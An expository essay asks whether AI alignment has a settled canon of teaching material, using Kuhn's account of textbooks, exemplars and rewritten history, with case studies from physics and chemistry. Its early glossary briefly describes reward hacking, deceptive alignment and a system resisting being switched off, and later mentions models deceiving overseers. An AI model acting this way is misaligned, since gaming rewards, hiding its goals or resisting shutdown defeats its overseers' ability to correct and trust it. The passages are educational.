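# Textbooks and Standard Courses as Evidence of a Settled Canon in AI Alignment

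## What would it mean for AI alignment to have a settled canon?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, accidents and governance. Many people now learn about alignment through organised teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs the free online course *Technical AI Safety*, says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

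A canon is the body of works, problems and claims that people in a field generally expect a newcomer to know. In physics, for example, students in most countries work through the pendulum and the inclined plane, whichever textbook their teacher prefers. If alignment had a settled canon, teachers working independently would choose much the same material, and would still choose most of it a few years later. The question has some importance because Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), treated training on shared solved problems as part of what makes a science mature.

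Researchers already disagree about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, classify definitions by what is being aligned and to what, and they identify three broad priorities in the machine-learning literature. Some researchers want a model to carry out reliably the tasks that people give it (task reliability). Others want AI systems, as companies actually deploy them, not to create or worsen bad social trends (social judiciousness). A third group worries about very capable future systems that work towards outcomes people would not want, up to seizing control (takeover avoidance). The phrase "AI alignment" originated around 2016 among the people worried about takeover, and academics and companies adopted it from them. A definition in terms of intended goals fits task reliability best, but it can also cover takeover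 avoidance, since hardly any developer intends a takeover. Even the narrower phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).

### The ideas that newcomers learn

Developers often train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting the system to raise the score. The score, or reward, stands in for what they want, and they can easily choose a bad stand-in, a mistake called reward misspecification. If the system then finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended, this is called specification gaming or reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up could tip out its own bin and pick up the same rubbish again.

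Even when the reward is good, a system can learn a different goal that happens to give the same results in training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained on game levels where the coin is always at the far right may learn to run right, and it will then run past a coin placed elsewhere. Teachers often class problems with the reward as "outer alignment" and problems with the learned goal as "inner alignment". MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a topic for each. The most worrying inner failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goal behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it.

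Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, which could make a wrong goal dangerous even when it sounds harmless. For example, a system whose only goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem will do better with more computers and cannot finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and to resist being switched off.

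The remaining ideas are ways to address these problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a hand-written reward with human judgement. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. A chatbot can learn to be courteous this way, but it can also learn to flatter if the people comparing the answers like flattery.

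RLHF works only as well as people can judge the answers. Scalable oversight is therefore a subject of its own, which studies how people can supervise an AI system on work they cannot check directly. One approach is to have a system that does mathematics write its proof in steps small enough for a person to verify each one.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A stock example is the induction head, a component of a language model that searches the earlier text for the current word and copies what came after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

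Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can copy itself onto another computer. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how idealised agents reason and decide, and much of it does not concern any existing AI system. For example, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan and independent researcher John Wentworth discuss agency in *E. coli* and in financial markets.

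### Why researchers call the field pre-paradigmatic

Alignment researchers have called their field pre-paradigmatic, a term they take from Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is the set of achievements and commitments that a scientific community shares and works from. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that students learn to copy and extend to new cases; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry among Kuhn's own examples. Normal science is research that solves puzzles within an accepted paradigm. A pre-paradigmatic field has none of this in common, and its schools still disagree about the basic problems, the methods and the standards for judging an answer.

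Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, has the kind of settled canon that alignment is supposed to lack. Most of its papers report one of a few types of result, such as a new algorithm or a proof that no fast algorithm exists, so a trained reader can see where a paper fits in the field without knowing who wrote it. Readers of alignment research have often had to start from the author's name to know which school's assumptions to expect.

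Wentworth had argued for the label "pre-paradigmatic" by late 2021, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He wrote that the field lacks both the answers to its problems and the right ways of framing them. He quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations", and told newcomers to expect the same, with much of their effort spent explaining why they had chosen their problems and tools. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the agent foundations group Dovetail, applies the word both to that speciality and to alignment in general. According to the entry, researchers have no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

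Alignment researchers disagree partly because they want to know what will work on systems more capable than any they can test. When two physical theories predict different outcomes, by contrast, someone can run the experiment. Richard Ngo, who compiled the reading curriculum *Alignment 201*, warns his students for this reason not to assume a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction. Researchers also dispute how much a success with current models shows about future ones, so an experiment that one school considers decisive may not persuade another.

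Some of this has dated. Few people would now write, as Wentworth did, that alignment is "largely a problem which hasn't happened yet". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, claims that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including compliance with the written specification of their behaviour. It adds that the improvement is too small for the rising stakes. Shared measures would be a step towards normal science, but someone worried about takeover can accept all of these measurements and still doubt that they apply to a model that is hiding its goals.

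The label has critics inside the field too. One objection is that Wentworth's advice misreads Kuhn. A paradigm wins by solving a problem that rival schools also consider important, as Benjamin Franklin did when he explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Explaining one's own frame to colleagues would not be enough. Another objection is that alignment researchers are trying to build a safe, powerful system, whereas Kuhn mostly described sciences that explain nature. People also use his vocabulary loosely. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) refers in passing to "the AI Safety paradigm", as if there plainly were one. "Pre-paradigmatic" is best read as many researchers' view of their own situation, not as the result of a measurement.

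### Books, surveys, reading lists and exercises

A field can have a competent, widely known textbook and still have no paradigm. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes artificial intelligence as a whole as a field without a paradigm, citing the AI textbook as evidence. On this account, the textbook lacked the clear dependence of later chapters on earlier ones found in textbooks on mature subjects. It explained the standard topics well, so the fault lay with the field. Finding a textbook on alignment would therefore not settle whether the field has a canon, and a report on its teaching material has to look at what kind of thing each item is.

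A textbook is a book that teaches a subject systematically. Its author has to decide what order to teach the topics in, work out which ones depend on others, and choose definitions to use throughout. A popular book is written for general readers and doesn't need any of this. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a popular book that grew out of interviews with researchers. Its sales are evidence of public interest, but very weak evidence of agreement among specialists.

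Survey papers summarise the research literature, mainly for people who do research or are about to. A survey can be as long as a textbook and can include teaching aids. The one by Barez and colleagues runs to about 180 pages before its appendices and comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings. But a survey is expected to cover its field, and it can describe six approaches side by side without identifying which of them a beginner should learn.

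The compiler of a reading list has even more freedom, and can assign two opposed essays for the same week and leave the argument to the students. Ngo's *Alignment 201* goes further and lets students choose among three tracks, one of them on agent foundations, for two of its weeks. The distinction between core readings, which the course requires, and optional ones matters a lot here, because a long list of optional readings can include almost everybody.

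In exercise courses, students mostly solve problems. The main example is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London programme of four to five weeks built on coding exercises. An exercise writer needs a task that a student can finish and a way to check the answer. This requirement brings exercise courses closer than any reading list to Kuhn's exemplars. It also limits what they can cover, because a question that still confuses researchers makes a poor exercise, however important it is.

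### Three levels of agreement

Two courses can share topics, works (by assigning the same papers), or solved problems (by having students do the same exercises). Their teachers can also agree about claims, meaning what is true and what works. Agreement of one kind doesn't imply agreement of another.

Agreement on topics is the easiest kind to find. BlueDot advertises five subjects: alignment and RLHF, mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), AI control (ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do), and scalable oversight. MAIA's summer 2026 programme has counterparts for all five. But courses with the same headings can teach very different material. Under "evaluations", one teacher might cover tests for self-replication and another tests for demographic bias, and Jha and colleagues point out that these call for very different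 methods. Barez and colleagues divide interpretability into six research orientations, including an "ambitious" one that aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms and a "pragmatic" one that judges methods by their usefulness on specific safety tasks. A teacher from each of these two camps could teach a week on interpretability without assigning any of the same papers.

Courses with different readings can still teach the same solved problems. Hardly any physics student reads Newton, and Kuhn remarked that textbooks recount a science's great achievements but seldom in their original form. One course might assign the original paper on induction heads while another has students find an induction head in a small model, and both groups would learn the same example. A small overlap between two reading lists is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, and a shared exercise is better evidence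 of a shared exemplar than a shared reading is.

A shared reading list also doesn't imply shared beliefs, since a work can be canonical because everyone has read it and argues with it. Wentworth, for example, recommends two pieces to newcomers who want to understand why alignment is hard, but tells them that lots of people disagree with both. He wants readers to know the pieces well enough "to have an informed disagreement".

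Suppose two teachers assign the same two texts on interpretability and deception. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that mechanistic interpretability may help researchers characterise, and intervene on, a model's internal representations of deception. In the other text, a survey, Barez and colleagues think it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for crucial failures that behavioural tests do not catch well. The texts do not contradict each other, since one expresses a hope for the research and the other a doubt about its present state. But even with identical syllabuses, one teacher could conclude that interpretability will detect a deceptive model, and the other that nobody should rely on it to do so.

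People can accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether it is an improvement. Jha and colleagues give the example of a model that makes fewer things up. Someone concerned with misinformation will welcome the change, but someone concerned with takeover may object unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because a model that understands the world and its own situation more accurately could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Both people could teach the same technique from the same paper, but one would present it as a danger.

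## What did Kuhn say textbooks do?

Two scientists can accept the same solution to a problem and disagree about what makes it a good one. Kuhn thought this happened even in physics, so he looked for the source of scientific agreement more in the problems students practise on than in the principles they could recite. He gave part of the argument in a 1959 lecture, "The Essential Tension", then published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962 and "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" in 1963. His 1969 postscript to the book revised some of his earlier claims.

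According to *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* (2024), Kuhn thought textbook science misleadingly reconstructs how scientists reach their results, but also drives normal science. His account of training explains how it could do so.

### How set problems teach a theory

Kuhn thought that students, for some time after they start, find out what a theory means by doing the problems at the end of the chapter. Philosophers of science had usually assumed instead that a student first learns the theory, with some rules for applying it, and then does the problems for practice.

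Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma, which equates the force on a body with its mass times its acceleration. A student can memorise the formula quickly, but it doesn't identify the force or the acceleration in a particular situation, and the equation the student has to solve takes a different form in each case.

Free fall is the easiest case. If we ignore the air, the only force on a dropped stone is its weight, mg, where g is the acceleration that gravity produces near the ground. Let s be the distance the stone has fallen and t the time. The acceleration is then d²s/dt², the rate at which the speed changes, and the law becomes

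mg = m d²s/dt²

A simple pendulum is a small weight, the bob, on a string of length l. The string keeps the bob on an arc, so only the part of its weight that points along the arc can change its speed. When the string is at an angle θ to the vertical, that part is mg sin θ, and the acceleration along the arc is l d²θ/dt². The law is now

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

The minus sign is there because the force always pulls the bob back towards its lowest point.

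Kuhn's third case is a pair of oscillators that affect each other. We can picture two bodies on springs, with one spring tying the first body to a wall and another joining the two bodies. The equation for the first body is

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the displacements of the two bodies, k₁ and k₂ are the spring stiffnesses, and d is how far the joining spring is stretched when both displacements are zero. Moving k₁s₁ to the right-hand side leaves mass times acceleration on the left and two spring forces on the right, which is f = ma again. But the equation for the first body contains s₂, so the student also needs a matching equation for the second body and has to solve the two together.

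Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch", because a physicist has to design the right version of it for each new situation. He said students learn to do this by solving problems. He noted that they regularly complain that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but can't do the problems. The difficulty usually goes away when a student sees that a problem is like one he has already solved. A pendulum bob, for example, is like a falling stone that has to follow a curve. After enough problems, the student sees the forces and accelerations in a new set-up as other physicists do. Kuhn borrowed Michael Polanyi's phrase "tacit knowledge" for this ability, since people get it by doing science and not by learning rules.

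Researchers extend a theory in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its original height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see the ball as similar to a pendulum with all its weight at one point. Christiaan Huygens then studied a solid pendulum, whose weight is spread along its length. He imagined it as many of Galileo's pendulums tied together that could be released from each other in mid-swing. Each would then swing up to its own height, but their common centre of gravity could rise only as far as it had fallen.

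Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a hole in a tank as another pendulum of this kind. In a very short time the centre of gravity of the water drops slightly. If every particle then flew upwards as high as its speed allowed, the centre of gravity would have to rise by the same amount. From this he could work out the speed of the jet. This depends on the principle usually stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn argues that these words are almost useless to someone who hasn't worked the problems.

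Kuhn's evidence is the students' complaint and this episode from the history of mechanics. He cites no experiments on how students learn, so his claim that beginners learn what a theory means from its problems is plausible but has fairly little support.

If Kuhn is right, a scientific community can do without an agreed statement of its principles. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared tools from John Dalton's atomic theory, such as the rule that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight. They still argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. People who have practised on different problems can also disagree unexpectedly. Kuhn reports that an investigator asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium was a molecule. The chemist said yes because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases,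 and the physicist said no because it has no molecular spectrum. Patton, in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, treats education as a key element in Kuhn's explanation of incommensurability, the lack of a common standard for comparing rival paradigms.

### Why a narrow training might help research

In "The Essential Tension", Kuhn argued that a scientist has to be a traditionalist as well as an iconoclast, because the people likely to break with a tradition are those with firm roots in it. According to *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, he gave the talk at a University of Utah conference on how to identify scientific talent, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had set off a panicked flow of federal money into American science education. His audience probably didn't expect the argument, since the usual view there was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice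 and practise "divergent thinking".

"The Function of Dogma" makes the same case more bluntly. Rasner (2025), in *On anomalies and scientific revolutions*, summarises it as arguing that mature sciences need to train people to adhere strongly to the foundations of their paradigm, and asks how criticism is possible after such training.

Kuhn argued in *Structure* that the training itself helps researchers notice when a theory is failing. Researchers who take the foundations for granted can spend years on detailed problems that they expect to have solutions. When every attempt at one fails, they have reason to think that something is wrong. A group that constantly argued about its foundations would have trouble telling a failure of the theory from ordinary disagreement. Kuhn accepted that this education is narrow and rigid, "probably more so than any other except perhaps in orthodox theology",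 and that it is bad at producing people who find a fresh approach. He thought the community could tolerate this as long as somebody, usually young or new to the field, came up with the alternative.

Scholars still dispute how dogmatic this makes normal science. Schindler (2024), in *Normal science*, argues that even sympathetic commentators are wrong to call Kuhn's normal science dogmatic and uncritical. Kuhn did use the word "dogma" in his own title, but his remarks about training don't settle the question, because a student can accept a theory on authority and later become a researcher who is very critical of results within it.

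### How the past comes to lead to the present

After a scientific revolution, the old textbooks are out of date because the profession's language, problems and standards have changed. Kuhn observed that the new textbooks usually include a little history, either in an introductory chapter or in scattered references to great names. They cover only the parts of earlier work that look like contributions to the problems in the book. Students then feel that they are joining a long tradition that, in Kuhn's words, "never existed".

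Newton had already done this to Galileo. He wrote that Galileo had found that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo did have a theorem about distances and times, but his discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces, let alone a uniform force of gravity. Newton credited him with answering a question that Galileo's own paradigm gave him no way to ask.

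The free-fall exercise makes this an easy mistake. Cancelling m from both sides of mg = m d²s/dt² shows that the acceleration is g, so for a stone that starts from rest, s = ½gt². A student who derives Galileo's result from Newton's law in a couple of lines could hardly avoid thinking that Galileo was working on the first part of Newton's problem, so the same page can provide both the training and the false history.

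Dalton rewrote his own past in three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. In all three, he describes an early interest in the proportions in which elements combine, the problem he became famous for solving. According to Kuhn, this problem seems to have occurred to him only together with its solution, when his work was nearly complete. The accounts omit that he brought into chemistry questions that had previously belonged to physics and meteorology.

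Dalton also lacked some of the facts that later supported his theory. It required one oxide of copper to contain twice as much oxygen as the other for the same weight of copper, but Joseph Proust, an excellent experimentalist with views close to Dalton's, had measured a ratio of 1.47 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and took almost another generation to bring the measurements into line with it. Textbooks make the 2 to 1 ratio look like something anyone with a balance could have found.

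Kuhn's last example is Robert Boyle, whom elementary chemistry textbooks credit with the definition of a chemical element. Boyle said he was only paraphrasing a traditional definition, and he gave it in order to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn considered the mistake trivial in itself, but he was concerned that many such mistakes together create the impression that scientists have always pursued today's aims and have added one discovery to another like bricks to a building.

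Kuhn did not accuse textbook authors of bad faith. Their job is to teach students quickly what the profession thinks it knows, and going through the facts and laws one at a time is a good way to do that. While a paradigm seems secure, they also have little reason to give space to discarded ideas. Kuhn quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who said that a science "that hesitates to forget its founders is lost". Kuhn amended this, saying that scientists remember their founders' names but forget or revise their works.

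Kuhn granted that the comparison with Orwell's *1984*, where the rulers rewrite the past, had some merit. Virmajoki (2025), in *How to create a discipline*, suspects historians of science of rewriting Kuhn's role in the same way. They pay him little attention, although his ideas still shape their field. Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, objects that Kuhn's thesis is one-sided, since scientists also exaggerate revolutions.

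### Fleck's four kinds of science writing, and Comte's two ways to teach

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, had written about how scientific communities form and pass on their beliefs in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, which came out in German in 1935. He distinguished four kinds of science writing:

- Journal science is provisional and personal. The authors report their own results, with their doubts, and the articles don't add up to a consistent whole.
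- Handbook science puts the results in order. The compilers have to decide which concepts are basic, which methods are acceptable and whose work to leave out.
- Textbook science introduces students to the field.
- Popular science is for outsiders. Its writers omit the details and most of the controversy, so everything looks simpler and more certain than it does to a specialist.

Kuhn wrote in his preface that Fleck's almost unknown book anticipated many of his own ideas and helped him realise that those ideas might need to be placed in the sociology of the scientific community. Wilson counts the focus on textbooks in the chapter on rewritten history among the ideas that Kuhn owed to Fleck. However, in his foreword to the 1979 English translation of Fleck's book, Kuhn said that Fleck's discussion of handbooks might be the source of his own remarks about textbooks, but that Fleck had been making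 a different point.

Fleck thought the selecting and ordering happened mainly in handbooks, which specialists write for each other, and he said little about textbooks. Kuhn gave that authority to textbooks, and he gave exercises a role they don't have in Fleck's account. They also disagreed about popular science. Fleck thought its simple certainties influence the experts in turn. Kuhn thought popular books are modelled on textbooks and describe the same results in more everyday language.

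The nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte had distinguished two methods of teaching a science, which *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* calls historical and theoretical. The chapter describes the theoretical method as presenting a science without its history, as a system of rational conclusions. In his *Course of Positive Philosophy*, which began to appear in 1830, Comte argued that teachers have to teach a new science historically, by going through the original works in order. Later, these works can be recast as a general system, and teachers gradually switch to teaching that system.

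This is close to Kuhn's contrast between fields with and without textbooks, but Comte and Kuhn give different causes. Comte thought the change comes as knowledge accumulates, partly because the original works become too many to read. Kuhn thought it depends on agreement. Comte's reasoning therefore implies that a field with thousands of papers and several hostile schools would be ready for a textbook, while Kuhn's implies that it would not.

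On either account, the theoretical method can do harm. *“Textbook Science” before and after Structure* argues that science textbooks still use this method, and that it hides the part played by historical accident when no rule decides between two theories. Kuhn and his mentor James Conant preferred historical case studies. Kuhn had taught for five years in a case-study course that Conant had started at Harvard, so he knew that science could be taught differently. He still thought the theoretical method was immensely effective at preparing people for normal science.

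### Can a field have a paradigm without a textbook?

In music, painting and literature, students learn from the works of other artists. In history, philosophy and the social sciences they have textbooks, but even elementary courses also assign original sources, both classics and current research. Kuhn thought that, as a result, students in these fields always have competing solutions in front of them and must eventually judge between them for themselves.

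Kuhn wrote in 1962 that students in the natural sciences relied mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. Many courses assigned even graduate students only material written for students. Up-to-date textbooks gave them the content of the classics more briefly and precisely. He had remarked in "The Essential Tension" that the natural sciences have no collections of "readings".

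Kuhn's strongest claim about textbooks is in the chapter on rewritten history, where he says that a growing reliance on "textbooks or their equivalent" always accompanied a field's first paradigm. Textbooks became common only in the early nineteenth century, and before then, he says, famous works such as Newton's *Principia* did a similar job. So a field can have a paradigm without an ordinary textbook, as long as people use something else in the same way. Kuhn based the "always" on his reading of a fairly small number of cases, nearly all from the physical sciences.

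Having textbooks doesn't show that a field has a paradigm either. The social sciences had plenty of them, and Kuhn left open which parts of social science had paradigms. He said that new journals, specialist societies and a place in the curriculum had usually come with a first paradigm in the sciences, but that by his own time people valued them for their prestige. He made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a social need and can acquire all these things without a paradigm. Alignment may well belong with them, since many people enter it to prevent harm.

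Kuhn made the question harder in his 1969 postscript by saying that the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms too. When the field matures, it gets a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever person will succeed. A school could presumably write a good textbook long before then, and its students would learn a canon that the other schools reject.

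Kuhn also said that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of people rather than to a subject, and that these groups may have only about a hundred members. All physicists begin with the same exemplars, but their training later diverges. Solid-state physicists and field theorists, for instance, both use the Schrödinger equation but share only its more elementary applications. Anyone looking for a canon therefore has to say which group's canon they mean, because a small specialty might have one while the wider field does not.

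### Three tests for a canon

Kuhn never wrote a checklist for this, but his account implies three tests that we can apply to a field's teaching materials.

One sign of a settled canon is that independent teachers use the same exemplars. Kuhn thought that a historian who looked through the textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises of a mature specialty would usually find a clear core of solved problems and techniques, along with some achievements whose status was still in doubt. A shared definition or chapter heading is not enough, because students can know a formula such as f = ma without knowing how to apply it. The teachers don't have to agree on why the solutions work. Chemists, for example, used the same solutions while arguing about whether atoms existed.

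Another test is whether textbooks replace the original papers. Where they do, students can get close to the research frontier without reading the field's founding papers, and researchers can start where the textbook stops and write short articles for colleagues who already know the basics. Kuhn noticed that scientists in such fields were more likely to damage their reputations by writing a book than to improve them. A textbook that teachers assign alongside many original papers would fail this test. But failure is harder to interpret than success, since teachers may assign the papers only because nobody has had time to write a textbook that could replace them.

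The last test is whether the materials tell the field's history as steady progress. They should present earlier researchers as working on today's problems, and either omit abandoned approaches or treat them as early versions of current ones. This is the weakest of the three tests, because Kuhn thought that people in every field are tempted to write history backwards, and a single school can do it as easily as a united science. But he also suggested a change that could be counted in footnotes. If a revolution changes how a community sees its past, its researchers should cite different older works.

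## Do historians of science accept Kuhn's account?

Historians who study scientific training mostly agree with Kuhn that it shapes the research people later do, including which questions they consider good. They mostly reject his view that textbooks only record what research has already settled. Kaiser (2013), in *Epilogue*, calls Kuhn's assessment of textbooks "exaggerated and dismissive". Kuhn had claimed that science students learn entirely from textbooks and that textbooks contain only finished achievements.

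Kuhn also helped to discourage historians from studying teaching and textbooks. Badino and Navarro (2013), in *Pedagogy and Research*, point out that he gave teaching a new importance in the philosophy of science, but described textbooks as so misleading about the past that historians had little reason to read them. Systematic research on science teaching took off only in the late 1990s. Even since then, according to Simon and García-Belmar (2016), historians have often treated education and textbooks as marginal to their larger questions.

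### Mendeleev's textbook

Kuhn thought textbooks come after a scientific revolution and pass on its results. The best-known counterexample is the periodic system of the elements, which Dmitri Mendeleev worked out while trying to finish a textbook. Physics Today's *A look at the first published periodic table* (2019) describes this, drawing on Michael Gordin's biography of Mendeleev.

Mendeleev began teaching the general chemistry course at St Petersburg University in October 1867. Most chemistry textbooks in Russian were translations, and chemistry was moving so fast that they were out of date when they appeared. He signed a contract to write his own, *Principles of Chemistry*, in two volumes by 1869. He delivered the first volume in late 1868, but it covered only eight of the 63 known elements. In January 1869 he had to find a way to fit the other 55 into the second.

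He knew that some elements form families, such as the halogens (reactive non-metals like fluorine and chlorine) and the alkali metals (soft, reactive metals like sodium and potassium). When he listed the elements by atomic weight, the families recurred. Fluorine (19) came just before sodium (23), and chlorine (35.5) just before potassium (39). He put similar elements in the same row, which gave him an order to teach them in.

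Mendeleev's table, at first a teaching aid, only worked with gaps in it, so he put question marks where he needed elements with atomic weights of 45, 68, 70 and 180. Later he became convinced that he had found a law of nature and that the missing elements existed. He dropped the heaviest, revised the weights of the other three to 44, 68 and 72, and predicted their properties. Chemists found all three: scandium (45.0) in 1879, gallium (69.7) in 1875 and germanium (72.6) in 1886.

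Mendeleev confirmed the order of events in a lecture twenty years after the discovery, saying that he had already expressed in the *Principles* the ideas he presented to the Russian Chemical Society in March 1869 (extract in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*). The German chemist Julius Lothar Meyer developed a similar system, and he too was prompted by writing a textbook, according to the Science History Institute's *Julius Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Ivanovich Mendeleev*. Badino and Navarro suggest that writing a textbook might lead to discoveries because it is already a kind of research, in which the author has to fit new results together with old ones over a wider range of topics than a research paper covers.

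Ordinary research also deserves some of the credit. Earlier attempts to order the elements had failed because chemists were confused about how to determine atomic weights. Mendeleev and Meyer had both heard Stanislao Cannizzaro present a solution at an 1860 congress in Karlsruhe. In *D. I. Mendeleev's concept of chemical elements and the principles of chemistry*, Kaji (2002) adds that Mendeleev thought of elements as a stable level of matter, whatever they might be made of, and so avoided speculating about a single primordial substance.

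The *Principles* was a textbook in Kuhn's sense, since he meant books written especially for students, and Mendeleev wrote it because his students needed it. Mendeleev himself denied that it was one. Science First Hand's *Mendeleev on a Path to the Law* quotes him saying in 1876 that it "is not a textbook" but an account of all his ideas, and that he did not stick to it in his lectures. Excluding the book for these reasons would save Kuhn's claim only by changing the definition of a textbook.

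A better defence of Kuhn separates having an idea from getting it accepted. In *Science historian Gordin discusses Mendeleev's periodic table, now turning 150 years old* (Princeton University interview, 2019), Gordin says people remember Mendeleev's table, and have largely forgotten five earlier ones, because Mendeleev made predictions that came true and fought hard for sole credit. Boeck (2021) quotes the chemist Karl Seubert, who wrote that the system had a resounding success only when experiments confirmed the predictions one after another. Kuhn could therefore say that chemists accepted the idea because of research, although Mendeleev got it from a textbook.

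Even on this defence, a result can get into textbooks early. In *Dating the First Appearance of Mendeleev's Table in a German Textbook*, Hidalgo (2025) used advertisements and catalogues to show that the first German textbook with the table, by Rammelsberg, came out in 1872, although its title page gives 1873. This was about three years before the discovery of gallium, so at least one author was teaching the table before most chemists had accepted it. The historians Kostas Gavroglu and Ana Simões have argued that early textbooks in a discipline can be written to consolidate a consensus on its language and practices. An author who includes an idea in an early textbook may therefore be hoping to create agreement rather than reporting it.

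### Who decides what goes into a textbook?

Scientists don't fully control textbooks. Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, Antonio García-Belmar and José Ramón Bertomeu-Sánchez, who have studied French chemistry textbooks in detail, describe writing a textbook as a negotiation among the author, the public, the press and the state.

Historians have found extreme cases, away from the main scientific centres, in which textbooks are poor evidence of what scientists accepted. In northern Italy in 1796–97, under Napoleonic rule, education laws established the new French chemistry of Antoine Lavoisier. In Portugal, Vicente Coelho Seabra introduced the same chemistry in a textbook around 1790, but teachers did not adopt it. The country had no community of chemists, and the Inquisition limited public discussion. In the Greek-speaking parts of the Ottoman Empire, merchants were the most powerful readers, so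 many textbooks covered practical geometry, geography and commerce, and very few covered physics or chemistry. The textbooks alone are not enough to conclude that Italian chemists had accepted Lavoisier or that Portuguese chemists had rejected him.

Textbooks also leave out things that practitioners know. Anders Lundgren has shown that chemistry textbooks often omitted local industrial methods. Josep Simon's *Communicating Physics* (2011) is about how people made, sold and adapted Adolphe Ganot's physics textbooks in France and England between 1851 and 1887. On this approach, the teachers and publishers who handle a textbook help form the discipline along with its author.

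In 2012 the history journal *Isis* published a special section on textbooks, edited by Marga Vicedo. Her introduction lists questions for historians that go well beyond revolutions, such as how religion, the state and economic pressure affect what publishers produce. Wang (2020), in *A Research on Kuhn’s Theory of Science Textbooks*, reports two arguments that Adam Shapiro made in the section. The first is that popular science books have to appeal to their readers, whereas administrators or teachers choose school textbooks and governments often regulate them. The second is that publishers may need new textbooks because the purpose of teaching has changed, even if the science hasn't. A course for future physicists needs a different book from one meant to produce informed citizens.

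Vicedo studied psychology textbooks and found that many did not remove recent discoveries to make the subject look consistent, and that they explored new ideas much as journal articles do. Mary Smyth had earlier found that introductory psychology textbooks are fairly definite about biology, physiology and statistics, but more tentative about psychology itself.

These studies are weaker evidence against Kuhn than they may seem. His claims were about how universities train natural scientists, so they mostly don't cover school textbooks, and he expected the social sciences to be different. Smyth's result even supports him, since the same authors wrote more confidently about the more mature sciences.

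Her method also helps to judge how settled a subject is. In *Laboratory Life*, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had sorted scientific statements into five types by how heavily they are qualified, from claims tied to a particular person and particular conditions to things that everyone takes for granted. Science textbooks contained many statements just short of the taken-for-granted end, of the form "A has a certain relationship with B", with no mention of who thinks so. If a field's textbooks attribute most of their claims to named researchers, the textbook writers probably don't think those claims are settled.

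The outside pressures still make it hard to infer agreement from a single book, but they are less of a problem with many books if different publishers, governments and examiners were involved. If such books all contain the same solved problems, agreement among scientists is the most likely explanation, though it may not be if the books all prepare students for the same examination.

### Coaches, seminars and diagrams

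A textbook also gives little idea of what students did, so historians have turned to lecture notes, problem sheets, students' notebooks and examination papers.

Andrew Warwick, in *Masters of Theory* (2003), studied the Mathematical Tripos, the Cambridge mathematics examination. Candidates prepared in small groups with private coaches, who taught such distinctive ways of solving problems that other physicists could recognise them outside Cambridge. In particular, the coaches trained students to find closed algebraic expressions, and to avoid approximations and infinite series. The pendulum is an easy way to see the difference. For very small swings, a full swing takes a time of

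T = 2π√(l/g)

where l and g are the string's length and the acceleration due to gravity, as before. This is a closed expression. If the string starts at a larger angle θ₀, the formula becomes

T = 2π√(l/g) (1 + θ₀²/16 + ...)

and the corrections go on for ever, so the student has to decide where to stop.

The Tripos affected research as well. James Clerk Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) is one of the major works of nineteenth-century physics. Warwick argues that Maxwell wrote it to address teaching difficulties that arose after electromagnetism entered the examination in 1868.

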